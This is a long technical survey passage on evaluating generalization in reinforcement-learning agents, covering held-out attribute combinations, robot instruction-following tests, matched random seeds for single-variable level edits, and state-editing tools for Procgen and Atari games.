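The difference was clearer on a harder task. The agents learned to pick up ten objects and to put three of them on a bed, and were then tested on putting the other seven there. They succeeded 40% of the time in the grid and 63% in a 3D room. When Hill and colleagues made the grid view move with the agent, success rose to 60%. They think this helped because the agent always appears at the same place in the image. In control experiments, merely hiding part of the grid did not have the same effect.

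Seeing the objects from several angles also helped. An agent that could move around scored 100% on a version of the colour and shape test, while a nearly identical network that had to choose from a single picture scored 80%.

The number of different objects in training also mattered. Hill and colleagues taught agents to follow instructions such as "find a box" and "find a not box", then tested "not" with objects the agents had only been asked to find. Agents trained with "not" on 6 objects chose correctly 40% of the time, while those trained on 100 objects did so 78% of the time. The room held two objects, so guessing would give 50%. The agents trained on 6 objects therefore tended to go to the object they were told to avoid. Recording their score only as a failure would hide that they had learned something other than negation.

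These results matter when choosing between small and rich worlds. If an agent fails on a held-out combination in a flat grid, its view of the grid may be part of the cause. Making the grid scroll with the agent is an easy way to check this.

### Colour, shape and texture without an instruction

Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, went further and confounded three attributes completely. Their agents received a reward for choosing the odd one out among four objects. In training, the correct object was unique in colour, shape and texture at once. In the test, one object had a unique colour, another a unique shape and a third a unique texture, while the fourth had no unique attribute. Any of the first three was a valid answer, and the agent's choice among them showed which attribute it used.

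Agents trained only on the reward tended to choose by colour. Other agents were also trained to predict a short explanation that mentioned only one of the three attributes. These agents chose by that attribute more than 85% of the time, even when it was shape or texture. The explanations did not change the reward, and the agents did not receive them during the test.

The same kind of network could use texture after a different training signal, so the colour preference did not show that the agents were unable to use it. But ease of learning probably affected which attribute the agents relied on. In a related 2D task where the relevant attribute varied, agents without explanations learned to use position and colour, and generally did not learn to use shape or texture at all.

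### Do robots follow the instruction or the scene?

The gSCAN and ReaSCAN scores are now mostly of historical interest, but robotics still has the same problem. Vision-language-action models are networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Many of them score close to the maximum on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. To test what those scores reflect, *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed one aspect of the tasks at a time: object layout, camera viewpoint, the robot's starting position, the instruction, lighting, background or sensor noise.

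Modest changes in the camera viewpoint or the starting position cut success from 95% to below 30%, while changing the instruction had little effect. Further experiments showed that the models tended to ignore the instruction completely and follow the familiar scene, so their steady success under changed instructions is not evidence of good language understanding.

Rewording an instruction cannot reveal this, because an agent that never reads the instruction is unaffected. *See What Matters* (2026) describes how LIBERO-Plus uses a language model to rewrite instructions, adding distracting context or changing how much reasoning they need. A more informative edit keeps the scene and asks for a different object in it. Suppose that in training a bowl scene always came with "pick up the bowl" and a mug scene with "pick up the mug", although each scene contained both objects. This is another table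 with empty cells:

| | "Pick up the bowl" | "Pick up the mug" |
|---|---|---|
| Bowl scene | training | *empty* |
| Mug scene | *empty* | training |

An agent that follows the scene succeeds in both training cells and picks up the wrong object in both empty ones.

Newer models do better under many of the LIBERO-Plus changes. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) reports 69.7% success with changed cameras, 66.0% with changed starting positions and 80.1% with changed instructions. However, the method in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) makes a robot much less sensitive to visual changes, but the robot still scores low on changed instructions. Handling visual changes and paying attention to instructions seem to be separate problems.

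There is some evidence that a recent model does use the text. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) tests models at three levels of severity, and these are the success rates for one of them, GR00T-N1.7:

| Change | Mild | Medium | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrased instruction | 61.5% | 62.0% | 61.0% |
| Typing errors | 61.0% | 56.0% | 42.5% |
| Shifted camera | 63.0% | 46.0% | 29.0% |

The drop to 42.5% suggests that the words affect what the model does, since typing errors could not lower its score if it ignored the instruction. The drop does not show that the model follows the words' meaning, because garbled text might disrupt the robot's movements even if the scene determines which object it picks up.

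### Rotating the empty cell

Testing a single held-out combination cannot show whether an agent generally fails to combine attributes or only struggles with that combination. One of the networks that Wu and colleagues tested on ReaSCAN scored 92% when the new combination was the phrase "yellow square", 87% for "small cylinder" and 42% for red squares. Someone who had run only one of these tests could have concluded that the network combines attributes well or that it does so poorly, depending on the test.

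Even which network scores higher can depend on the held-out combination being tested. Qiu and colleagues built a second set of tests, with commands that located one object relative to another, and tested their transformer with and without the part that links the command to the grid. Removing that part raised the score for targets to the south-west of another object from 50% to 87%, but lowered the score for yellow squares from 50% to 11%.

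The remedy is to hold out each cell in turn. With four colours and three shapes, this would need 12 training sets, but holding out three cells at a time reduces the number to four:

| Training set | Held-out cells |
|---|---|
| 1 | red circle, green square, blue cylinder |
| 2 | green circle, blue square, yellow cylinder |
| 3 | blue circle, yellow square, red cylinder |
| 4 | yellow circle, red square, green cylinder |

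Every colour still appears with at least two shapes, and every shape with three colours. With five training seeds per set, this requires training 20 agents instead of 60. If each agent takes 40 minutes to train, that is about 13 GPU hours instead of 40.

The design also includes a control, because agents from sets 1 to 3 have trained on red squares and those from set 4 have not. If the first group finds red squares 95% of the time and the second 40%, leaving red squares out of training caused the gap. If both groups score 40%, red squares are hard for some other reason, such as poor visibility. A similar gap in all 12 cells would point to a general failure to combine attributes, while a gap in only one would point to a problem with that cell.

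Rotation does not fix the distractor problem, though. If every held-out object still appears in training as a distractor, agents may learn to avoid all of them, and the resulting gap in every cell would look like a general inability. The held-out objects therefore can't appear as distractors either, and Hill and colleagues excluded them from both roles in one of their experiments. But the agent then sees the object for the first time in the test, so it might fail because it doesn't recognise the object. Running both versions separates the two problems.

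### Recording the wrong choice

The other remedy is to record which object the agent reaches when it makes a mistake. Suppose the instruction is "find the red square", and the level contains a red square, a red circle, a blue square and a blue circle, all equally easy to reach. Different faults lead to different choices:

| What the agent does | Red square | Red circle | Blue square | Blue circle |
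|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combines both words | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Uses only the colour | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Uses only the shape | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Understands both words but avoids red squares | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Ignores the instruction and picks at random | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

An agent that uses only colour and one that uses only shape both score 50%, but they can be told apart by their mistakes. Episodes in which the agent reaches no object need a separate count, because they may reflect a loss of skill. In the bed task, for instance, Hill and colleagues' grid agents failed both by moving the wrong object and by running out of time.

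The agent that avoids red squares has the lowest accuracy in the table, but it must be able to combine colour and shape, because it avoids red squares while still approaching red circles and blue squares.

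## Changing one variable in a seeded level generator

Suppose an agent told to find a red square goes to a red circle. To test whether the circle's colour attracted it, an experimenter could make the circle blue, leave the rest of the level alone, and run the agent again. A single-variable edit like this changes one latent variable and leaves all others as they were, except those that must change as a result. Such an edit takes some care in a generated world because rerunning the generator with the same level seed and one changed setting often produces a very different level.

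### One extra draw changes the rest of the level

A level generator gets its randomness from a pseudorandom number generator, an algorithm that turns a seed into a fixed sequence of numbers that look random. Whenever the code needs a number, it takes the next one in the sequence. The same seed therefore gives the same level only if the code uses each number for the same purpose.

Here is a toy generator for a platform game, in which `digit()` takes the next number from a sequence of digits:

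```
function make_level(seed, n_platforms = 3, n_enemies = 2):
    rng = Stream(seed)
    level.width = 20 + rng.digit()
    repeat n_platforms times:
        add a platform at column 1 + 2 * rng.digit()
    repeat n_enemies times:
        add an enemy at column 1 + 2 * rng.digit()
    level.coin = 1 + 2 * rng.digit()
    return level
```

Say that one seed gives the digits 4, 7, 2, 8, 1, 5, 9, 3. An experimenter who wants to know how an additional platform affects the agent runs the generator twice with this seed, first with three platforms and then with four:

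| Digit | Three platforms | Four platforms |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | width 24 | width 24 |
| 7 | platform at 15 | platform at 15 |
| 2 | platform at 5 | platform at 5 |
| 8 | platform at 17 | platform at 17 |
| 1 | enemy at 3 | platform at 3 |
| 5 | enemy at 11 | enemy at 11 |
| 9 | coin at 19 | enemy at 19 |
| 3 | (unused) | coin at 7 |

The generator now places the new platform with the digit that used to place the first enemy, so the enemy and everything after it each use the next digit in the sequence. This moves the coin from column 19 to column 7. If the agent now behaves differently, the reason may be the coin's new position rather than the platform.

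The extra draw changes only the objects placed after it. This generator places the coin last, so changing how the coin is placed would not affect the other objects. In a real generator, it is harder to tell what will change, because draws often sit inside branches and loops. For example, code that picks a random square and tries again if it hits a wall may need one draw in one maze and three in another.

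Epidemiologists have the same problem when they simulate an outbreak with and without a vaccine. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) describes a program that draws one random number to decide whether a person catches a disease and, only if they do, another to set the incubation time. If a vaccine protects the first person, the program skips their incubation draw, so the next person's infection depends on a different number. Vaccinating one person can therefore change whether the next falls ill, even though the model includes no contact between them.

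Averaging over many levels reduces this noise, but it gives up the main advantage of testing in pairs. Suppose the agent's results in the original and the edited level have the same variance $v$ and a correlation of $\rho$. The variance of their difference is then

$$2v(1-\rho).$$

If each result has variance $v = 0.25$ and the two are uncorrelated, the variance of their difference is 0.5. With a correlation of 0.8, it is 0.1, so a fifth as many pairs give the same precision. Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024), in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*, matched the random numbers in several disease models and in some cases needed less than a tenth as many simulations. Reusing a seed without matching the draws gives little of this benefit. Buffalo and colleagues point out that the correlation can become negative, which makes a shared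 seed worse than two unrelated ones.

### Keeping the other draws in place

#### Edit the finished level

The simplest remedy is to let the generator finish and then change the result:

```
level  = make_level(seed)
edited = copy(level)
edited.coin = 7
```

Moving the coin after the level has been generated takes almost no work, and it can't shift any of the generator's random draws because they have all been made. If the coin's new position should itself be random, the experimenter should draw it from a separate random stream, since some games keep drawing from the level's stream during play and an extra draw would shift the later ones.

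The method fails when the generator has used the old value to build something else. For example, if it put a platform under the coin, moving the coin leaves it hanging in the air and the platform in its old place. Widening a finished level is harder, because something has to fill the new columns.

#### Give each variable its own stream

Another remedy is to stop the variables from sharing a sequence:

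```
rng_platforms = Stream(hash(seed, "platforms"))
rng_enemies   = Stream(hash(seed, "enemies"))
rng_coin      = Stream(hash(seed, "coin"))
```

A hash function combines the level's seed with each variable's name to make a new seed, so each variable has its own stream of random numbers. Adding a fourth platform uses the next number in the platform stream and leaves the enemies and the coin where they were. Klein and colleagues use named streams this way, with one for each kind of random decision.

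Within a stream, though, the draws can still shift. If every platform needs a column and a height, and the experimenter fixes the height of the first one, that platform uses one number fewer and all the later platforms change. Buffalo and colleagues therefore recommend giving each individual draw a name:

```
column = 1 + 2 * random_digit(seed, "platform", i, "column")
height = random_digit(seed, "platform", i, "height")
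```

Here, each number depends only on the seed and its own name, so there is no sequence to shift. This need not be slow. They mention two suitable algorithms: one takes about twice as long as a common standard generator and the other is slightly faster, though computing the names takes extra time.

The names determine which objects count as the same in both levels. If the experimenter deletes platform 2 and the code renumbers the rest, platform 3 gets the deleted platform's random numbers. A name mustn't include anything the edit changes. If an enemy's name contains the coin's column, moving the coin changes the enemy too.

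Sometimes there is more than one reasonable choice about which random values to keep the same. Buffalo and colleagues give the example of a patient who sees a different health worker in the second simulation. The random part of the infection risk could be tied to the appointment, and so stay the same, or to that particular pair of people, and so change. An experimenter who replaces a blue key with a red one faces a similar choice, because the red key could be the same key in a new colour or a new key with its own position. A test of colour should treat it as the same key so that its position doesn't change too.

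The main drawback of separate streams is that the experimenter has to rewrite the generator. The rewritten version also produces a different level for each seed than the old one did, so it can't reproduce particular levels from earlier work.

#### Draw the same number every time

If rewriting the whole generator is too much work, it may be enough to keep the number of draws constant:

```
columns = six values of 1 + 2 * rng.digit()    # always six draws
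add platforms at the first n_platforms of these columns
```

The code always draws six random numbers, however many platforms the level needs, and ignores any it doesn't use. Klein and colleagues do the same in an example where three simulated people have positions 0, 5 and 21 in a list, so the program draws 22 numbers and uses three. In a level generator, the extra draws take almost no time.

This works only if the number of draws has a known maximum. A loop that tries random squares until it finds a free one has no such maximum. One fix is to list the free squares and pick one with a single draw. However, removing a wall lengthens the list, and with many free squares this changes the pick a quarter to half of the time, depending on where the new square falls in the list.

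A better generator gives each square a random priority keyed to its coordinates and puts the object on the free square with the highest priority. Opening one more square then moves the object only if the new square has the highest priority. If 120 squares were already free, the chance of that is 1 in 121.

#### Save the state and change it

The last remedy leaves the generator alone and works on the running game:

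```
env.reset(seed)
state  = env.get_state()
edited = copy(state)
edited.coin_x = 7
env.set_state(edited)
```

Procgen's functions for saving and restoring state let an experimenter edit an episode partway through or start any number of variants from the same moment. If the saved state includes the current position in each random stream, the variants also resume their random draws from the same point.

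Editing a saved state requires learning its format, which can be a long string of bytes and may differ between versions of the game. Some simulators, such as certain rewritten Atari games, make this easier by exposing the state as named variables. The method fails if the saved state leaves something out, or if the game stores the same fact in two places and the edit changes only one. It also has the same weakness as editing a finished level, since moving the coin does not move the platform.

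#### Random events during play

Two matched levels can still diverge once play begins. Cobbe and colleagues note that enemies in the Procgen game Chaser make pseudorandom choices that depend on the level seed. If all of a game's enemies draw from one random stream, removing one may change the others' behavior from the first step onward. Naming each draw after the enemy and the time step prevents this. An enemy that appears during play can be named after its source, such as "second enemy from the left-hand door". Buffalo and colleagues name simulated children in this way, after their parent and birth order.

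The agent also needs its own random-number stream if it samples its actions from its network's output probabilities. With one number per time step, it takes the same path in both levels until its observations differ.

### Comparing the two states

Every edit needs a check, however the experimenter makes it. The check compares the saved states before and after, prints every field that differs, and tests whether the agent can still complete the level:

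```
for each field in before or after:
    if before[field] != after[field]:
        print(field, before[field], after[field])
        require that field is in expected_changes
require solvable(before) and solvable(after)
```

The experimenter should write down the expected changes before comparing the levels. When the toy generator adds a fourth platform, the only expected change is the new platform. The comparison would also show changes to both enemies and the coin, so the mistake would be obvious before any agent played the level.

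Printing the old and new values can reveal errors that counting the differences would miss. Suppose a game stores its maze as a grid with one value per square. Moving the cheese should change two values: its old square becomes open, and an open square becomes cheese. If the experimenter accidentally moves the cheese onto a wall, two values still change, but the edit has also removed a wall and may have opened a shortcut.

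A placebo edit, such as moving the coin to where it already is, tests the editing code. The edited and original states should be identical, and the agent should take the same path in both if its random numbers match. Buffalo and colleagues suggest the same test with a vaccine that has no effect. Any difference reveals a fault, but the absence of one doesn't prove that a real edit will work, since a real edit may run a different branch of the code.

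Both the original level and the edited level need a solvability test. The original may be unsolvable even before the edit. Cobbe and colleagues believe that more than 99% of the levels in each Procgen game are solvable, but their generators do not guarantee it. The edit then bypasses any precautions the generator takes against unsolvable levels.

In a gridworld, a shortest-path search is enough to check that a level can be solved, provided the search follows the rules for ending an episode. In *Cheese on a Dish*, touching the dish ends the episode, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues treat a separate dish as an obstacle when they compute the path to the cheese. Moving the dish into a corridor can therefore put the cheese out of reach even if the walls stay the same. The path must also fit within the time limit. In a platform game, the search takes more work because it has to include jumps. If an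 agent or a person gets the coin, the level is solvable, but an agent's failure to get it doesn't show that the level is unsolvable.

### Side effects that follow from the edit

Adding a platform can move the coin because of the order in which the generator draws random numbers, a problem that better code removes. But when the experimenter moves the coin, no code can prevent the route to it from changing too. The new route may be longer, pass more enemies or require a harder jump, and the coin may be off the screen at the start.

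An experimenter can tell the two apart by tracing how the edit caused the other change. If the edit did so only by altering the number of random draws, the experimenter can and should remove that link. If the change follows from the geometry or the rules of the game, it is inseparable from the edit. The experimenter can then only measure the side effect and choose edits that keep it small, for instance by moving the coin between places that are equally far away.

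Comparing game states usually doesn't show changes in the length of the route or the number of enemies along it, because games rarely store these values. The experimenter has to calculate them for both levels and record them with the result.

The experimenter can move the coin by itself or together with the platform under it. Both edits are reasonable, and it is worth running both because an agent that gets the coin only when the platform moves too may have learned to look for a coin on a platform.

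### What Procgen, C-Procgen and CARL let an experimenter set

Procgen offers little control over single variables. The options listed in *Procedurally Generated Game-Like RL Environments (Gymnasium port)*, the documentation of a version for a newer programming interface, include the lowest level seed, a difficulty mode, and several switches for the artwork. An experimenter can replace the backgrounds with plain black, restrict a game to one visual theme, or turn its objects into single-coloured rectangles. None of the listed options sets the number of platforms or the position of the coin.

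The difficulty mode selects a distribution of levels rather than controlling an individual level. Cobbe and colleagues note that difficulty varies widely within each mode. *C-Procgen* (Tan, Wang and Wang, 2023) shows cases in which an "easy" level is harder than a "hard" one.

C-Procgen is a modified version of the Procgen suite that exposes more than 200 parameters, or contexts, across the 16 games. Some concern the rules, such as the maximum episode length or how far the player can see. Others set rewards, the player's speed and jumping ability, map size, or details of one game, such as the initial size of the fish in BigFish. The experimenter can give each of several parallel games its own context and change it between episodes.

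The extra control adds little running time. Each game step is about 11% slower than in Procgen. Reading a context takes about a fifth as long as a Procgen step, and setting one takes about two thirds as long, but an experiment usually does each only once per episode.

However, setting a context can change more than one variable. The game Ninja, for example, has contexts for the minimum and maximum number of sections in a level. If each section takes several random draws, going from six sections to one shifts every later draw. Changing the player's mid-air control, another Ninja context, is more likely to leave the layout unchanged because it affects how the player moves rather than what the generator builds. In either case, comparing states from the same level seed before and after the change would show whether the layout changed.

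Experimenters can also use C-Procgen to read the context, meaning the values the generator set for each episode, without editing it. They can then check, for instance, whether an agent fails mainly in levels with many sections. This is only a correlation across different levels, but it can suggest which variable to edit.

CARL, the library that Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues (2022) introduce in *Contextualize Me*, starts from named parameters and avoids procedural generation. A seed, they point out, carries no meaningful information about the environment it produces. CARL takes established environments and makes properties such as friction, gravity, the mass of an object or the distance to the goal explicit. For each context $c$, the environment is

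$$M_c=(\mathcal S,\mathcal A,\mathcal T_c,\mathcal R_c,\rho_c).$$

Every context has the same states $\mathcal S$ and actions $\mathcal A$, but the rules of motion $\mathcal T_c$, the reward $\mathcal R_c$ and the distribution of starting states $\rho_c$ can depend on the context. In an empty grid, for example, moving the goal from the agent's right to its left changes the reward but not the effect of any move.

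An edit in CARL replaces $c$ with a context that differs in one parameter. This makes the factors of a crossed design easy to set, and lets the experimenter measure how far a parameter can move from its training range before performance drops. But the environment may still draw its starting state at random, so the experimenter has to match that too. Most of CARL's parameters are also physical. If a robot misses its target on a slippery floor, it has probably become worse at moving, so the miss is little evidence about its goal.

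### Editing a saved Procgen maze

Moving one object in a Procgen level usually means changing the game's code or its saved state. *procgen-tools*, the software that Mini and colleagues (2023) used to study one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents, changes the saved state. It decodes Procgen's saved bytes into named fields, including the grid size, the objects, the background image, the maze dimensions, and the state of a random number generator for the artwork. One function moves the cheese to a chosen square, such as (6, 7). The experimenter then writes the state back into the game and redraws the maze to see the result.

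Comparing states also requires the decoded fields. The comparison should check for wrong coordinates in small mazes. Procgen pads these mazes with walls to fill a 25 by 25 grid, so a wrong coordinate can put the cheese in the padding, where the mouse can never reach it.

Mini and colleagues made pairs of images of the same maze with and without the cheese. They also put the mouse on each open square of a maze in turn and recorded the probability the network gave each possible move. Comparing these probabilities before and after an edit shows the edit's effect at every square, without noise from randomly chosen actions.

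### One maze with 122 cheese positions

A gridworld built for such tests requires none of this decoding. A level in *Cheese in the Corner* consists of the walls, the mouse's starting square and the cheese's square, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues can move the cheese by changing only its square, without having to match any random draws.

In their fixed-layout test, the experimenters used 122 copies of one maze, one for each square where the cheese could go. The mouse took up one more square, and the other 46 of the maze's 169 squares were walls. Each agent played 512 steps in every copy, enough for at least four episodes, and the experimenters coloured each square by the average return when the cheese was there.

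They made such a map for every training method and every share of distinguishing levels in training. Besides ordinary training, they used methods that search for levels where the agent falls far short of the best possible return and train on those more often. Agents trained with the more advanced methods, or with more distinguishing levels, generally got the cheese from a larger part of the maze, though some still had blind spots.

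The main test with random levels could not have shown this. It used 256 levels, or about 1.5 for each square of the grid, and each had its own walls and starting square. An average return of 0.7 in such a test could mean that the agent gets the cheese about 70% of the time wherever the cheese is, or that it nearly always gets it in one half of the maze and much less often in the other. The map distinguishes these cases and allows a direct comparison of neighbouring squares. If the mouse reliably gets the cheese on one square and misses it on the next, the difference must be due to the cheese's position or its consequences.

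The longer walk to some squares has little direct effect on the colours, because the best possible return falls only from 0.98 to 0.96 when the path grows from 20 steps to 40. A much lower return means that the mouse often missed the cheese or took a very long time to reach it. If there is no path to a square, every agent scores zero there, so the experimenter should mark such squares separately before looking for blind spots.

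High returns need to be compared with a baseline, like the invisible coin in CoinRun. Even a mouse that only runs to the corner would collect any cheese on its route, which would leave a bright trail on the map from its starting square to the corner. For a baseline, one could run the same agent again with the cheese grid blanked out in its observations. Squares that are bright only when the cheese is visible are evidence that the mouse responds to it.

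Each map comes from a single maze and from the first of eight training seeds, so a blind spot could be peculiar to that maze or that agent. Repeating the test on twenty mazes with 122 cheese positions each would take about 1.25 million steps per agent, less than 1% of the 200 million used to train it. If the blind spots stay in the same part of the grid when the walls change, the agent probably has trouble with that location. If they move with the walls, the route is more likely to be the cause.

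The same kind of edit can also be part of training. One of the methods, ACCEL, makes new training levels by applying 12 small random edits to old ones. In the main experiments, these edits could add or remove walls and move the mouse's starting square, but not the cheese. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues also let the edits move the cheese, ACCEL could prevent goal misgeneralization even if the original generator always put the cheese in the corner.

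## Simulators that let the experimenter set hidden game state

In *Cheese in the Corner*, an experimenter can move the cheese with one line of code because the simulator stores its position in a named variable. Moving an object is much harder in Atari games, the most common test environments for reinforcement learning. Researchers usually run these games in the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), which emulates the Atari 2600 console and executes the original programs. The games' source code is not public, so to move an object, an experimenter has to find where its position is stored in the console's 128 bytes of memory.

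### From bytes to objects

*OCAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2023) describes software that converts the bytes in an Atari game's memory into a list of objects with positions, sizes and colours. To work out what each byte meant, its developers tracked the objects on the screen while people and agents played, and looked for bytes that changed along with them. They also changed bytes one at a time and watched what happened to the picture. They found that a single byte can combine an object's type, its orientation and its distance from an anchor point. Some things, such as the mazes in the Pac-Man games, are not in memory at all.

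Finding the right byte is only part of the problem. A simulator suits controlled edits if it offers four things:

- Readable state. The experimenter can look up where each object is and compare the values before and after an edit.
- Writable state. A new value takes effect and lasts. In the maze game Amidar, the enemies seem to follow a fixed timetable of positions, as Tosch, Clary and colleagues observed in *TOYBOX* (2019). An enemy that an experimenter moves would jump back to its timetable at the next step.
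- Valid rendering. The picture matches the new state. In many Atari games the picture freezes for a few frames after events such as the player's death, so an edit made then would not reach the agent's input at once.
- Repeatability. The same state, random numbers and actions always lead to the same result.

### Intervenidar and states that play cannot reach

Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, met these requirements for one game by writing Intervenidar, their own version of Amidar. The player moves along a grid of 88 line segments and earns points the first time it covers each one. Touching one of the five enemies ends the episode. The game always starts in the same state, and the experimenter can change the segments, the enemies and the player's position without editing the source code.

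Witty and colleagues divide the states for testing an agent into three groups. On-policy states are those the agent normally reaches by following its own policy. Off-policy states are those it could reach by acting differently but normally doesn't. Unreachable states are valid in the game, but no sequence of actions leads to them from the state where training starts. An example is the opening position with one segment already filled in.

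Off-policy states need no special simulator. The researchers produced them by letting a person or another agent play for 100 to 900 steps before the tested agent took over, or by making the tested agent take 10 or 20 random actions. The drawback is that several latent variables change together. If a person plays the first 500 steps, the player's position and the filled segments both differ from those in the agent's own game at that point, so either difference could explain why the agent then does badly. In Intervenidar, an experimenter can change the player's position alone, the segments alone, or both, which gives a small factorial design.

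The agents were deep Q-networks (DQNs), which estimate the future reward of each action and pick the highest. They received the last four frames of the game as greyscale images. Witty and colleagues made five kinds of edit before play began. As a check on difficulty, they also trained an agent on each altered version:

| Edit | Score of an agent trained with the edit, as a share of the baseline |
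|---|---|
| Add one vertical segment | 94% |
| Shift one enemy 1 to 20 steps along its path | 74% |
| Remove one to four enemies | 14% |
| Fill in one to four segments | 77% |
| Start the player in a random free place | 90% |

The ordinary agent did worst when segments were already filled in or the player started somewhere new. In one example, filling a single segment cut its reward about tenfold, even though this brought the level closer to completion. In the worst cases the agent mostly stood still, and the episode often ended before it had covered a single segment. Difficulty can't explain these results, since agents trained with the same edits earned 77% and 90% of the baseline. The agent trained without enemies earned only 14%, which is odd because removing enemies should not make the game harder. That agent may have learned badly, so its score is of little use in interpreting the enemy-removal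 test.

A second measurement depends less on difficulty. Witty and colleagues compared the reward the network predicted from a state, $\hat v(s)$, with the reward it went on to earn, $v_\pi(s)$:

$$\text{error}(s)=\hat v(s)-v_\pi(s).$$

A good network would predict a low reward in a hopeless state, so its error would be small. The errors were small and centred on zero in the ordinary game, but the agent consistently overestimated its reward in off-policy and unreachable states. The conditions with the largest errors also had the lowest rewards.

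Starting each training episode with 50 random actions made training more varied, and the resulting agent outperformed the ordinary one in every condition and earned almost twice as much in the unreachable states. The improvement in unreachable states needs explaining, because random actions can only lead to reachable ones.

Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2024), in *Explore-Go*, offer an explanation using a cross-shaped gridworld with the goal in the centre. Each of four training tasks started the agent on a different arm with a different background colour. Along the shortest paths, colour and arm were perfectly confounded, so the agent could choose the right move from colour alone. But an agent that wandered before heading for the goal saw each colour on every arm, so colour no longer predicted the arm. Unlike ordinary PPO agents, agents that explored this way at the start of each episode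 also coped with background colours they could never have encountered in training.

### Toybox and the tunnel in Breakout

Tosch and colleagues' Toybox software extends the approach to three games: Amidar, Breakout and Space Invaders. Each game stores the settings for the start of an episode, such as the list of enemies, separately from the values that change between frames. An experimenter can pause a game at any moment, export either set as text, edit it, load it back and resume. The researchers wrote each of their experiments in fewer than 200 lines of code, excluding the code that loads the agents. They also proposed using edits to the game state to check saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that influence a network.

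One experiment tested the well-known claim that agents playing Breakout dig tunnels on purpose. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. A ball that gets through a gap in the wall bounces around behind it and clears many bricks quickly. Researchers had seen agents open such gaps and suggested that they did so deliberately.

Tosch and colleagues tested each brick by removing all the others in its column, so that hitting it would complete a tunnel, and measured how long a PPO agent took to hit it. The median ranged from 17 to 400 steps, depending on the brick. The agent was very quick in one central column and somewhat slower in the column to its left and part of the upper left, while the other bricks all took about equally long. The agent sent the ball to the same places regardless of which bricks were left, whereas one that aimed for tunnels should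 have done so on both sides of the board.

The result is evidence against deliberate tunnelling, but only for this one agent. The times also lack a baseline. Measuring how long the agent takes to hit the same brick in a full wall would show whether the nearly finished tunnel made any difference.

The Amidar experiment shows why an edit has to last. Tosch and colleagues started the enemies close to the player and gave them four different movement rules, including the original timetable and one that made them chase the player. The agent did surprisingly well until the researchers disabled its jump button. It then died quickly under every rule except the timetable. Enemies on the timetable jump back to their normal positions, so starting them close to the player had hardly any effect under that rule, and the agent's survival there is weak evidence that it had memorised their usual paths. A fair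 comparison of the rules would start the enemies in their usual places.

### Making the game easier

Rewriting a game takes a lot of work, so HackAtari edits the emulator's memory as the original game runs. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, describe more than 224 variations of over 33 games.

Their Pong variation addresses a confound in the original game. The opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so an agent can estimate the ball's height from the paddle's position. Earlier work had concluded that agents do this. The edit reads the byte for the ball's horizontal speed. Whenever the ball is heading for the agent, it overwrites the opponent's height with the previous value, so the opponent's paddle stands still. The agent's task is still to return the ball.

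Most of the edits make the game easier or leave its difficulty unchanged. If an agent's score halves after an edit that adds enemies, the agent may have relied on a shortcut, or the game may just be harder. The second explanation is much less plausible when the edit removes enemies. To check that the edits were simplifications, Delfosse and colleagues also tested 128 people, each on one of 15 games. After 10 to 15 minutes of practice, each participant played the original and then the altered version, for 15 minutes each.

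The table shows scores before and after the edit. IMPALA is an algorithm that gathers experience from many copies of a game at once. The IMPALA agents here also used a larger network.

| Game and edit | People | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still | −15 → −12 | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Freeway: all cars stopped | 18 → 36 | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Frostbite: ice floes aligned and still | 1,373 → 7,540 | 5,431 → 198 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 |
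| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 460 → 2,431 | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Boxing: player coloured red | −3 → −1 | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Space Invaders: shields moved 3 pixels | 238 → 287 | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 997 → 674 | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 |

To compare games with different scoring, Delfosse and colleagues subtract the score $R$ of random play from the score $M$ in each version:

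$$\text{change}=\frac{(M_{\text{edited}}-R_{\text{edited}})-(M_{\text{original}}-R_{\text{original}})}{|M_{\text{original}}-R_{\text{original}}|}.$$

Random play scores −20.6 in both versions of Pong. The PPO agent's margin over random play therefore fell by 85%, from 38.6 points to 5.6, while people improved by 55%. Even IMPALA, the most robust of the algorithms that learned from ordinary images, lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games.

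The control fails for Ms. Pac-Man because people did worse in the new maze too. In the other games, everyone played the altered version last, so practice may account for some of the improvement. A group that played the original twice would have shown how much. Only eight or nine people played each game. The 95% intervals for the two versions don't overlap in Freeway and Kangaroo, but they do in Frostbite.

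In Kangaroo, removing the monkeys also removes a source of points, because the player, a mother kangaroo climbing to her baby, scores by punching them. Without monkeys, even a perfect agent might not reach 13,525 points. Many points were still available, since people averaged 2,431 in that version, but the PPO agent earned none.

The effect of a simplification can also depend on its details. A second Freeway variation stopped all the cars in a different arrangement, and the PPO agent's score rose from 31 to 39. Stationary cars alone were therefore not enough to make the agent fail, and their positions also mattered.

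### Changing the agent to explain a fall

Changing an agent's input can help explain why an edit lowered the agent's score. In Boxing, the ordinary agent, which saw the normal picture, fell from 99 to −1 after the edit. A PPO agent that received masks showing the objects but not their colours scored 96 in both the original and edited versions. This is good evidence that the ordinary agent relied on the player's appearance.

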